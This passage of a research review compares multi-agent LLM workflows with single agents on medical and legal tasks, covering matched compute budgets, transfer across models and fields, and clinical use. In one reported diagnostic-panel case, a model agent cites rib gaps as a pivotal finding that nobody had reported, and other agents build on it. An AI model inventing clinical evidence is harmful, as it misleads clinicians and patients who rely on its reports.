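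*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) likewise ranks mixture-of-agents first among four methods given equal compute, with each method using its best settings for that budget. This kind of comparison favours methods with more settings, because they have more chances to score well by luck. Even so, carefully tuned teams of agents may have a small advantage, though much smaller than the gains reported over a single plain answer.

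### Equal budgets for thinking

Counting calls is a rough way to match budgets, because one call can produce ten words of reasoning or ten thousand. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) instead limits thinking tokens, which a model uses for reasoning before its final answer. A single agent could use the whole budget, while a multi-agent system had to divide it among its agents.

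The questions required several linked facts, such as finding where the founder of a company's parent firm was born. They came from two collections, FRAMES and MuSiQue. Tran and Kiela tested five team designs:

- In the sequential design, a planner splits the question into ordered steps, and each worker does one step and passes on its result.
- In the subtask design, workers solve separate parts of the question in parallel.
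- In the roles design, two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic all work on the full question.
- In the debate design, two agents answer and then criticise each other.
- In the ensemble design, several workers answer independently and a judge picks the best answer.

The next table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over both collections and four models (Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro).

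| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

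With budgets of 500 tokens or more, the single agent had the highest average. The ensemble did badly on small budgets, probably because several very short attempts were worse than one longer one. Independent attempts help when added to a full answer, but on a fixed budget each attempt has to be shorter.

The single agent's lead at high budgets is also more impressive because it used fewer tokens than the teams did, as the budget was only a maximum. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, a single Qwen3-30B agent used about 1,300 on FRAMES and scored 26.3%, while the debate used about 4,100 and scored 24.0%.

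The clearest exception is the smallest budget, 100 tokens, where debate led the single agent by 8 points. Tran and Kiela say that this is too few tokens for useful reasoning in either kind of system. Most of that lead came from the Gemini models, for which the budget setting is only a guide. On FRAMES, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported 84 thinking tokens when it worked alone and 281 in the sequential team, far over the limit. The team scored 65.4% and the single agent 36.8%. With the two open models, which kept to the limit, debate led by only 2 points.

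Gemini also did slightly better in teams at the largest budget, averaging 51.8% with debate and 50.1% as a single agent. The nominal budgets were again equal, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's reported thinking-token use was about four times as high in debate. The single agent reached 51.1% with a longer prompt that told it to consider at least two interpretations of the question before answering. With the open models, that prompt made little difference or lowered scores.

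In an analysis of 1,175 MuSiQue questions, using Gemini 2.5 Flash with a budget of 1,000 tokens, the single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the sequential team got wrong, and the reverse was true for 72. The team considered about twice as many people, places and things as the single agent. This sometimes led it to an answer the single agent had missed, but the team also strayed from the question. In 23 of its 124 losses, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer.

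These experiments used text questions and no tools, so they don't test a legal team that searches for new cases or a medical agent that orders a scan.

### The argument from information

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do at least as well. It uses a result from information theory called the data processing inequality, and it has four steps:

1. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything available to a single agent (including its reasoning so far), and M the messages that agents in a team pass to one another.
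2. The agents write M from C alone, so M can be related to Y only through C.
3. The data processing inequality then gives I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C). Here I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Rewriting or summarising C can't add information about the answer.
4. Anyone who has C could write the same messages and then follow the team's own rule for choosing an answer. The lowest possible error rate with C is therefore no higher than the lowest possible error rate with M.

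In a medical panel, for example, a simulated cardiologist might leave a rash out of its summary of a patient's record. Another agent could then take the rash into account only if it had the full record.

The fourth step assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of everything in C, which real models don't do. They may overlook a line in the middle of a long record or follow an irrelevant detail. The inequality guarantees that the full record contains at least as much information as a summary, but a model may still answer better from the summary.

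Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with a sequential team after damaging the model's reasoning before it gave its final answer. They used Qwen3-30B on MuSiQue with a budget of 1,000 tokens. With undamaged reasoning, the single agent scored 26.0% and the team 22.9%. When random tokens replaced 30% of the reasoning, the single agent still led, 24.3% to 21.7%. At 70%, the team led, 22.5% to 20.0%. Adding 30 irrelevant sentences, which is much closer to the problem of a cluttered hospital record, didn't put the team ahead. The experiment therefore shows that a team can overtake a single agent, but not that this happens with ordinary long documents.

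The argument also fails if the team obtains new information. If an agent searches a legal database, its messages depend on the documents it found as well as on C, so the second step no longer holds. That step also fails if the team includes a second base model, which may encode facts that the first doesn't. But search gives a team no lasting advantage, since a single agent can use the same search tool and add the results to its own context.

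The text of an arithmetic problem fully determines the answer, so working through the steps adds no information in the mathematical sense, but a model does much better when it works through them. In the same way, a team's messages could help a model calculate an answer that it couldn't reach in one pass, even if they add no information. The inequality alone therefore can't show whether a real team will beat a real single agent, and the matched-budget experiments are the stronger evidence.

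### One conversation in place of a team

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* proves that a single conversation can reproduce a team of copies of the same model, and tests what replacing the team with one saves in practice.

Using a single conversation could save computation because the key-value cache stores the model's internal calculations for text it has already processed. Suppose five agents each read a 4,000-token patient record and everything written so far, and each adds 500 tokens. Five separate calls process 4,000 + 4,500 + 5,000 + 5,500 + 6,000 = 25,000 tokens of input. In one conversation, the model processes the record once and then only the additions, about 6,000 tokens.

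The experiments used GPT-4o mini on six benchmarks in coding, mathematics and question answering. They included workflows designed by AFlow, the automatic search program that did well in MedicalAgentsBench, and by OneFlow, a new program. OneFlow uses one model to propose better workflows and another to make them cheaper. The averages and totals below cover all six benchmarks.

| Workflow | Average score, separate agents | Average score, one conversation | Total cost, separate agents | Total cost, one conversation |
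|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFlow | 78.9 | 77.7 | $6.28 | $4.09 |
| OneFlow | 79.0 | 79.4 | $2.14 | $1.71 |

Merging the agents into one conversation cut the cost of AFlow's workflows by 35% and of OneFlow's by 20%, with similar accuracy in most cases. Choosing a smaller workflow saved more, since OneFlow's workflows cost about a third as much as AFlow's even with separate agents.

On HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require combining facts from several documents, AFlow's score dropped from 72.1 to 68.4 when one model played all the roles. This doesn't contradict the proof, which assumes that each role receives exactly what the separate agent would have received. In the experiment, the single conversation kept all the earlier text, so the input for later roles was longer and perhaps more distracting.

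The savings are also partly theoretical, because the researchers calculated what GPT-4o mini would cost with ideal reuse of the cache. When they measured Qwen3-8B on their own hardware, AFlow's workflow took 53.5 seconds per coding problem in one conversation and 55.0 with separate calls. OneFlow's took 4.8 seconds in one conversation and 4.3 with separate calls. None of the tasks was medical or legal, but many medical panels also consist of copies of one model, so their designers could easily run the same test.

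### Teams of models from different companies

A single model can't imitate a team whose members have different knowledge. *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives some of the best evidence that such teams help. They compared a panel of OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with each model alone and with panels of three copies of the same model.

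All the doctor agents received the same general instructions, with no specialties. They spoke in turn, each giving a ranked list of diagnoses. A supervisor agent challenged them and wrote the final list once they agreed, or after at most 13 turns. The tests used 498 rare-disease cases from RareBench and 165 difficult case reports from DiagnosisArena. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the correct diagnosis ranked first and the percentage in which it ranked in the top ten.

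| System | RareBench, first | RareBench, top ten | DiagnosisArena, first |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini alone | 31.8 | 53.1 | 32.1 |
| Gemini alone | 37.6 | 56.4 | 20.0 |
| Claude alone | 29.4 | 55.4 | 19.4 |
| Three o4-mini doctors | 32.7 | 52.3 | 35.8 |
| Three Gemini doctors | 36.6 | 51.9 | 33.9 |
| Three Claude doctors | 33.3 | 57.1 | 32.7 |
| One doctor of each kind | 39.3 | 61.4 | 36.4 |

The mixed panel did best on every measure. On RareBench, when a correct diagnosis anywhere in the top ten counted, it led the best single model by 4.9 points and the best same-model panel by 4.3. Both leads are close to what chance could produce with about 500 cases, and they shrank to 1.7 and 2.7 points when only the first diagnosis counted. On DiagnosisArena, the mixed panel got just one more case right than three copies of o4-mini. The most convincing result is that a panel of Gemini copies did worse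 on RareBench than Gemini alone, while the mixed panel did better.

Yuan and colleagues attribute this to complementary knowledge. A mixed panel can recover a diagnosis that one model misses if another suggests it. In one case, a baby had a small jaw, a cleft palate and an abnormal chest. Working alone, o4-mini missed the cause, cerebrocostomandibular syndrome, and Gemini and Claude each ranked it seventh. On the mixed panel, Gemini suggested it, and o4-mini then moved it to first place.

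In the discussion that followed, the Gemini doctor described "multiple posterior rib gaps" as a pivotal finding, and the Claude doctor and the supervisor then relied on it. No earlier message in the published transcript reports rib gaps in this patient; they had been mentioned only as a typical feature of the syndrome. The panel reached the right diagnosis, but it became more certain because of evidence it seems to have made up.

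A mixed panel can also lose a correct answer. In one kidney case, o4-mini ranked the correct diagnosis first, both alone and in its opening turn on the panel. The other two panel members preferred hormonal and metabolic explanations, and by the fourth turn o4-mini had dropped the correct diagnosis.

Yuan and colleagues did not match computing budgets when they compared the panel with single models. A single model gave one answer, while the panel could take up to 13 turns, each based on the whole discussion so far. They report no vote over repeated answers from one model. They also don't test the most obvious alternative, merging one list from each of the three models without discussion. They cite earlier medical studies in which such simple combinations beat the individual models, so the gain may come more from combining different models than from having them discuss the case.

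The mixed and same-model panels followed the same procedure, so their budgets were closer. But o4-mini supervised every panel in the main tests, so the Gemini and Claude panels were already mixtures. This may explain why Gemini rose from 20.0% to 33.9% on DiagnosisArena, close to o4-mini's own 32.1%. The mixed panel again ranked first in a test of other supervisors on 40 rare-disease cases. With Claude as supervisor, it put the correct diagnosis first in 42.5% of cases, compared with 27.5% for the Claude panel, a difference of six cases.

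Other experiments suggest that mixing models sometimes helps. When Zhang and colleagues let each agent pick at random from several models, all five debate methods improved. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, an automatically designed workflow that mixed GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly did no better than the best workflow using only one of them.

### Running time and the value of a second opinion

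Even if a team's gain comes entirely from extra computation, a hospital might be willing to pay for it. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfAgents*, measured what that would take. On MedQA questions with GPT-4o, they compared two panels with a single model:

| Method | Accuracy | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 48.6% | 2.1 seconds |
| Self-consistency | 51.2% | 10.6 seconds |
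| MedAgents | 58.8% | 113.4 seconds |
| ColaCare | 60.8% | 98.3 seconds |

ColaCare took 98 seconds, nearly 50 times as long as a single zero-shot answer. Zhao and colleagues describe the improvement from multi-agent panels like this one as often marginal, but ColaCare scored 12 points higher than zero-shot prompting and almost 10 points higher than self-consistency. A doctor with a difficult case might be happy to wait that long for the improvement.

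Their main experiment suggests that a better prompt can achieve much of the gain with less computation. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o's score on MedQA from 56.8% to 72.4% and took no extra time. ColaCare scored 79.9%, so the examples cut its lead from 23.1 points to 7.5. On medical questions from MMLU, the prompt with examples scored 78.3% and ColaCare 79.1%. Self-consistency with GPT-4o scored below a single zero-shot answer on all four question sets, which suggests that this version of self-consistency was a poor baseline.

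ConfAgents is designed to save time by calling in a team of agents only when the model is unsure. The model first gives each option a probability. Using a method called conformal prediction, the program compares these with the probabilities that the model gave to the correct answers on similar past questions, and keeps every plausible option. It sets the cut-off so that the correct answer should be among them about 95% of the time. If only one option remains, the program accepts it. If several remain, specialist agents look up evidence in a medical manual and the main model decides.

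With GPT-4o on MedQA, ConfAgents scored 80.2% in 9.1 seconds, about the same accuracy as ColaCare in a sixth of the time. ConfAgents also had access to a medical manual, an advantage unrelated to teamwork, but another test isolates the effect of calling the team selectively. With DeepSeek-V3, accuracy was 76.5% in 193 seconds when the full team handled every question, and 75.7% in 66 seconds when it handled only uncertain ones. The team's extra computation was mostly wasted on questions the model could already answer.

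## Do the gains carry over to other models, tasks and fields without retuning?

The gains sometimes carry over, but users can't count on it. In the largest controlled study, a team of agents with a central coordinator raised the average score on financial analysis from 35% to 63% but halved the average score on a planning game. Some debate methods help one base model and hurt another. Most of this evidence comes from outside medicine and law, because few researchers have tested an unchanged medical or legal workflow on a new model, task or field.

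### Three kinds of transfer

A user might give a workflow a new base model, a new task in the same field or a new field. To test whether the gain carries over in any of these cases, researchers have to keep the workflow's prompts, roles, number of agents, number of rounds and code unchanged. They also have to run the baseline in the new setting. Suppose a workflow scores 80% with an old model that scores 70% alone, and 90% with a new model that also scores 90% alone. The workflow's gain over the baseline has fallen from 10 points to zero, even though its score has risen.

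To test whether a gain carries over to a new base model, researchers can swap the model in both the workflow and the baseline and ask the same questions again. For a new task, they can keep the model and move from exam questions to, say, simulated consultations, changing only the instructions about answer format. For a new field, they might replace "medical" with "legal" in the MedAgents prompts and give the workflow bar exam questions. Also running a version retuned for the new setting would show how much of a lost gain retuning recovers.

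Some of the studies already described come close to the first two tests. MAI-DxO helped a range of base models in its designers' tests but mostly did not help in another simulator. L-MARS's large gain on recent law disappeared on the bar exam. MedAgentBoard used different agent systems for exam questions and data analysis.

### A new base model

In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran published debate methods with their official settings on five text models, using up to 500 questions per test. In LLM Debate, three agents answer, read one another's answers and revise. In DMAD, three agents must each reason in a different way, one of them by writing a program. The table gives each method's lead over self-consistency in percentage points. GPQA is a set of very hard science questions.

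| Base model | LLM Debate, MedQA | LLM Debate, MedMCQA | LLM Debate, GPQA | DMAD, MedQA | DMAD, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +3.8 | +1.4 | −0.7 | −6.0 | −4.2 |
| InternLM3 8B | +1.8 | −1.8 | −2.9 | −2.2 | −1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +3.4 | −0.2 | −1.1 | +0.4 | −7.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +0.6 | +2.8 | −0.9 | +3.8 | −6.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | +2.0 | +1.2 | −5.2 | +1.6 | −13.0 |

LLM Debate beat self-consistency on MedQA with all five models, using six calls per question to self-consistency's five. Each lead is within the margin of error of about 4 points, and the models answered the same questions, so the five results aren't independent. Still, this is the most consistent small gain from debate on a medical exam in this literature. On MedMCQA, debate led with only three of the five models, and on GPQA it scored lower than self-consistency with all five.

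DMAD's results depended much more on the base model. On MedQA they ranged from 6 points behind self-consistency to 4 points ahead, and were worst with Llama 3.1 8B. Perhaps weaker models carry out the unusual reasoning styles badly. Microsoft found the opposite with MAI-DxO, which helped weaker models most, so a user can't predict the effect of switching to a new model from its strength alone.

Li and colleagues conclude that debate helps more with reasoning than with knowledge, citing a rise from 79.8% to 84.2% over a single plain answer on the MATH competition problems. But LLM Debate beat self-consistency on MATH with only two of the five models. On the MMLU-Pro academic exam, it beat self-consistency with four models and tied it with the fifth. The choice of baseline can therefore change which field seems to benefit.

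### One set of designs on six kinds of task

Kim and colleagues compared the same team designs across tasks in their scaling study, whose lead author, Yubin Kim, also led the work on MDAgents. They ran 260 configurations, each combining a base model, a design and a benchmark. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Besides a single agent, there were four team designs:

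- Independent agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- A centralised team has a coordinator that divides up the work and checks the results.
- A decentralised team debates.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator and also lets agents message one another.

The researchers gave all designs the same prompts and tools and matched their reasoning tokens at an average of 4,800 per task. The next table shows scores averaged over the models, with only the best of the four team designs for each benchmark.

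| Task | Single agent | Best team | Best design | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | Centralised | +28.2 |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | Decentralised | +3.5 |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | 34.7% | Decentralised | +2.9 |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | Independent | +0.6 |
| Software engineering | 52.2% | 51.1% | Hybrid | −1.1 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | Hybrid | −22.2 |

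The largest relative gain, +80.8%, was in financial analysis, where the score rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. The largest relative loss, −70.0%, was on the planning task, where independent agents scored 17.0% and a single agent scored 56.8%. The table overstates the benefit of teams because it reports the best design, chosen after the results were known. Across all designs and benchmarks, the average relative change was −0.3%.

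Kim and colleagues explain the two extremes by whether the work can be split between agents. For a question about a merger, one agent can read regulatory news while a second reads company filings and a third assesses the effect on operations. In Minecraft, a single agent can build a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the item. When a centralised team split those steps between three agents, two did nothing useful because the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

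The shared budget makes such waste expensive. The single agent took 7.2 turns on average and the hybrid team 44.3. With 4,800 tokens each, that leaves about 670 tokens per turn for the single agent and 110 for the hybrid team. (The paper also describes the extra turns as a larger token budget, so the matching may be looser than this.)

By analogy, a team of agents seems more likely to help with legal due diligence, where agents can read separate contracts at the same time, than with a consultation, where each question depends on the last answer. But this is an inference, because none of the six benchmarks is medical or legal.

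### Does a team stop helping above 45%?

Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation to predict a configuration's score from the model, the task and the design. Two of its terms produce their best-known rule, that extra agents stop paying off once a single agent scores above about 45%. Let z be the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. In those two terms, the effect of a larger team is proportional to

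0.040 − 0.236z

The effect of using a team instead of a single agent is positive when the single agent's score is low and reaches zero at z = 0.17, converted to a score of about 45%. The proposed reason is that coordination adds overhead, and a strong single agent leaves few errors for a team to correct.

The direction is plausible, but the evidence for the exact threshold is weak. The 0.040 is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and a different value would move the crossing point. The conversion is also puzzling, because a crossing point above the average single-agent score should be higher than 46.6%. The two terms leave out other penalties in the equation, such as the one for inefficient teams on tasks with many tools. Office tasks are an exception to the rule, since the single agent scored 62.9% and debate still added 3.5 points.

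Configurations on the same benchmark resemble one another, so 260 of them provide much less evidence than 260 unrelated experiments. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the p-value for the −0.236 term rose from 0.004 to 0.105, which is no longer significant. They still call the loss of benefit their most robust finding, citing the single-agent score, which stayed significant. But that term is positive and mostly reflects that tasks easy for one agent are easier for any system. Another term that stayed significant gives better support, suggesting that designs which multiply errors lose more performance when the single agent is strong.

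Part of the effect may also be due to chance. If a single agent happens to score unusually well on a small test, an equally good team will tend to score lower. Two of the benchmarks had only 20 tasks per configuration.

### How well does the equation predict?

To check the equation, Kim and colleagues repeatedly fitted it to four-fifths of the configurations and predicted the rest. The cross-validated R-squared was 0.373. R-squared compares the prediction errors with those from always guessing the average:

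R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

The equation accounted for a little over a third of the variation, on a scale where guessing the average scores 0 and a perfect prediction scores 1. Most of that didn't depend on the details of teamwork, since a simpler version with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360.

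Kim and colleagues also report that the equation correctly predicted the best of the five designs for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for a version based on model ability alone. These configurations came from the same six benchmarks used to fit the equation. They acknowledge that predicting actual scores on a benchmark left out of the fitting is much harder.

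The equation did worse on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, which the researchers ran only on web browsing. It predicted that the hybrid team would be best with all three, but the hybrid team was never the best. With GPT-5.2, it scored 39%, below the single agent's 45%. The best team design still beat the single agent with every model, by 3 points with GPT-5.2 and by 14 with each Gemini model. On this task, the benefit of using a team carried over to newer models more reliably than the equation for choosing which team to use.

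In medicine and law, the 45% figure is at most a reason to test a single agent first. Several medical systems reportedly improved on MedQA baselines of 77% or more, far above the supposed limit. Guessing scores 25% on a four-option exam, so 45% there isn't comparable to 45% on an open-ended task. Kim and colleagues distinguish fixed questions, where voting can cancel errors, from tasks in which an agent acts, observes the result and acts again. The rule is about tasks of the second kind, which in medicine would mean sequential diagnosis rather than MedQA.

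### Settings that designers choose

Even a workflow that needs no training has settings that its designer must choose. Tang and colleagues tried different numbers of experts in MedAgents. The best combination was five experts on the question and two on the answer options for MedQA, MedMCQA and the MMLU subjects, and four and two for PubMedQA. They used these numbers in their main results and suggest that, because the numbers were so similar, the setting will suit other datasets too.

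That seems reasonable for another medical exam. But if they used the test questions to choose the numbers, the scores include some luck. With 300 questions, the best of five equally good settings would typically score about 2 points above the average of the five. The best number may also depend on the base model. In Kim and colleagues' tests on web browsing and similar work, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with a team of seven, while debating teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at a smaller size.

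In *Should we be going MAD?*, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023) tested whether settings carry over. They ran several debate and voting methods on GPT-3.5 with many combinations of prompts, agents and rounds. For each medical test, they picked the settings that had worked best on two other medical tests and applied them unchanged. They did the same with three non-medical tests.

On the medical tests, all but one of the methods beat a single agent on average, and the two best, self-consistency and Medprompt, don't use debate. On the non-medical tests, the single agent beat all but two methods. The settings therefore carried over fairly well between medical exams, but the advantage over a single agent mostly disappeared in other fields. Smit and colleagues conclude that the best settings tend to be specific to a dataset.

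Multi-Persona was the method that failed on the medical tests. In it, an "angel" agent proposes an answer, a "devil" agent argues against it and a judge decides. The devil has to disagree even when the angel is right, and the final answers were on average less accurate than the angel's opening answers. Smit and colleagues then added an instruction that set how readily the agents should agree, and after they adjusted it, debate could beat all the non-debate methods they had tested.

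This is a large effect for one instruction, and a user who uses the published version unchanged won't get it. Li and colleagues ran a debate method of the same angel-and-devil design with its original settings, and it scored 4 to 16 points below a plain prompt on MedQA with all five models.

Smit and colleagues take this to mean that debate isn't necessarily worse than other methods but is harder to tune. But a fair comparison has to tune the baseline too, and they found that single-agent scores also varied a lot with the prompt. On MedQA, Society of Minds, another debate method, scored 64% with its best settings, against 60% for the best single agent. With median settings, the scores were 61% and 59%. A hospital that can't repeat the tuning should expect a lead closer to 2 points than 4.

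### A search agent trained on Chinese law

Designers can also tune the base model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, did this for LegalSearch-R1, a single agent that answers questions about Chinese law. The agent can search the web, read pages and search a database of every historical version of 16 major statutes.

The dates matter because a court usually has to apply the law in force at the time. In one example, a couple left a handwritten will from 2001, a notarised will from 2002 and a recorded will from 2004, the year they both died. Under the Civil Code in force since 2021, the most recent will prevails. The agent found on the web that this rule had changed, retrieved the old Inheritance Law from the database and correctly chose the notarised will, which a recorded will couldn't override under that law.

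Fan and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and trained it by reinforcement learning on 3,584 questions from seven kinds of legal task. The model attempted each question eight times, and an attempt earned a reward of 1 if the answer was right and in the correct format, and otherwise 0. Training then made the better attempts more likely, in proportion to

advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight

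If two of the eight attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The researchers also added a bonus for steps where the model was uncertain, such as deciding whether to put a year in a search query.

The agent was tested on new questions from the same seven tasks and on six professional exams it had not trained on, including those for accountants, patent agents and judges. DeepPlanner is a web search agent with the same base model, also trained on the legal questions.

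| Model | Search tools | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 33.9 | 49.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 41.0 | 58.3 |
| DeepPlanner | Web | 39.2 | 53.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | None | 50.6 | 66.4 |
| LegalSearch-R1 | Web and statutes | 55.9 | 63.7 |

LegalSearch-R1 led DeepSeek-V3.2 by 5.3 points on familiar tasks but trailed it by 2.7 on the unfamiliar exams. Fan and colleagues read this as strong generalisation, because their small agent stayed close to a model many times its size and beat the other search agents by almost 10 points or more. It also improved on its own base model in all six exams, by an average of 14.1 points, which is nearly two-thirds of its 22.0-point gain on familiar tasks.

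A less favourable reading is that the lead over DeepSeek was narrow to begin with. One of the seven familiar tasks was to recite an article of law word for word, as it stood on a given date. LegalSearch-R1 could copy the text from its database and scored 96.7, while DeepSeek had to recall it and scored 63.3. Without that task, their averages are nearly equal, at 49.1 and 48.4. The unfamiliar exams don't ask for recitation, so the reversal there may have little to do with failed transfer. LegalSearch-R1's 2.7-point deficit on those exams is also within the margin of error for 768 questions. DeepSeek had no search tools, and giving it the same database would be a much better test of what the training added.

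The lead over DeepPlanner is too large to be due to chance, but it could come from the statute database, the training or both. When Fan and colleagues trained a version without the database, its average training reward ended at 0.469, compared with 0.561 with the database. They don't report how that version did on the unfamiliar exams.

These exams test transfer to new tasks, but not to a new field or legal system. All six are Chinese and multiple-choice, and the researchers acknowledge that the method may not suit countries where courts rely more on precedent. Tuned weights also can't be moved to a new base model, so the training would have to be repeated. This is a real drawback when base models improve quickly. Qwen3-8B, a newer model of about the same size, scored 8.7 points higher than Qwen2.5-7B on the unfamiliar exams with no search or legal training.

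### From law to other fields

A search of arXiv, the main preprint server for this research, found no study that moved a workflow unchanged between medicine and law, though one search could easily have missed such a study. The nearest test is *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (So, Jang and Kim, 2026), which moved workflows between law and five other fields, none of them medical.

They studied workflows that a program designs automatically. AFlow starts from a single prompt that asks the model to solve the problem. It then tests additions, such as a checking step, on training questions and keeps those that raise the score. AgentDropout starts with a team in which most agents can exchange messages, then removes the agents and links that contribute least. SPO, which Shao and colleagues tested alongside AFlow on medical questions, searches only for a better prompt. All such methods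 tune a workflow to the questions used in training. *Learning to Compose for Cross-domain Agentic Workflow Generation* (2026) describes the criteria that guide these searches as difficult to transfer between fields.

So and colleagues tuned each program on 60 or 100 questions from one field, froze the resulting workflow and tested it on all six fields. The base model was GPT-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. The legal questions, from the CaseHOLD collection, ask which ruling a passage of a court opinion refers to. The table gives accuracy in percent. For comparison, AgentDropout scored 63.5 and AFlow 61.7 when tuned and tested on law.

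| Other field | AgentDropout: law to this field | AgentDropout: tuned on this field | AgentDropout: this field to law | AFlow: law to this field | AFlow: tuned on this field | AFlow: this field to law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 41.8 | 38.9 | 61.8 | 40.8 | 33.0 | 56.0 |
| Mathematics | 65.5 | 63.8 | 62.2 | 66.4 | 59.8 | 48.5 |
| Linked facts | 57.4 | 58.4 | 63.2 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 51.7 |
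| Detective puzzles | 44.2 | 47.9 | 53.4 | 41.2 | 40.8 | 63.3 |
| Common sense | 70.0 | 72.5 | 0.6 | 68.9 | 73.8 | 38.2 |

The legal workflows held up well in other fields. They scored within 5 points of the workflow tuned for each field, and with both programs they beat it in science and mathematics. As evidence of poor transfer, So and colleagues point out that AgentDropout's legal workflow scored 63.5% on law but averaged 55.8% on the other fields. The other tests may simply be harder, so the comparison with each field's own workflow is better evidence.

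Transfer into law was less reliable. AFlow's workflows tuned on other fields averaged 51.5% on the legal questions, about 10 points below the one tuned on law. With a different base model, Qwen3-30B, the gap nearly disappeared, and scores ranged from 66.7% to 69.7% whichever field the workflow was tuned on.

The 0.6% in the table arose because the common-sense questions are all true-or-false, and workflows tuned on them kept answering "True" to questions that needed other kinds of answer. This failure also distorts another result. When So and colleagues kept AgentDropout's connections for law but took the agents' roles from other fields, accuracy fell by 15.2 points, while swapping only the connections lowered it by 0.6 points. They conclude that roles are more specific to a task than connections are. But moving whole workflows from other fields into law gives almost the same average accuracy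 as swapping only the roles, 48.2%, and leaving out the true-or-false workflow raises that average to 60.2%. Most of the loss probably comes from instructions about the form of the answer, which a user could fix in one line.

So and colleagues also argue that a workflow can score well in a new field even when its agents no longer work together as intended. In one case, an agent assigned to extract legal text tried to calculate the efficiency of an engine. They measured how closely each agent's output matched its role and differed from the other agents' outputs. When the workflow that AgentDropout had tuned on law was applied to science, this measure fell to 22% of its value on law, yet the workflow was more accurate than the one tuned on science. They call this "illusory coordination" and attribute the accuracy to the base model. Some of the fall would be expected anyway, because an answer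 about physics will resemble a legal job description less than an answer about law does. The measure also had almost no correlation with accuracy on most tests, so the roles may not have contributed much to accuracy on the legal questions either.

Their comparison of fields doesn't include the base model alone, so it is unclear whether any of these workflows had a gain to carry over. They also tried tuning a single workflow on a mixture of all six fields. With GPT-oss-20B, its scores were close to those of the specialised workflows in most fields. With Qwen3-30B, AgentDropout's mixed workflow scored 70.0% on law but only 5.6% on science.

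## Do benchmark gains carry over to clinics and law offices?

Studies of AI in clinics and law offices often merge the question of whether people do better work with AI with the question of whether an agentic workflow does better than the plain model inside it. There is good evidence that AI helps with legal work, at least for law students. There is much less evidence comparing workflows with plain models. The closest comparison tested three specialised legal research tools against ChatGPT with web search. All four were about equally accurate, but the legal tools cited better sources.

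### What changes in practice

Most patients who visit a clinic have an ordinary complaint, so false alarms matter more there than on an exam. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have a serious disease, and a system flags 9 of them along with 5% of the other 990. About 50 of its 59 alarms are false. An agent that argues for overlooked diagnoses may raise scores on a test set of rare diseases, but in this clinic it could easily add more false alarms than true ones.

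Clinicians and lawyers also work with less complete information than exam questions provide. A patient's record may leave out an allergy, and a client may not think to mention a letter that decides the case.

Finally, a doctor or lawyer usually reads the output before anyone acts on it. In their survey of legal agents, Liu and colleagues describe designs that leave the final decision to a human. The errors that matter are the ones the reader misses. If a plain model makes 20 errors in 100 answers and the reader catches 15, five go unnoticed. A workflow that makes 10 errors is no safer if the reader catches five, perhaps because the errors are subtler or the output is too long to check closely.

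### AMIE with real patients

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is Google's system for interviewing patients by text. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues tried it with 100 adults who had urgent care appointments at a Boston primary care clinic in 2025 (*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, 2026).

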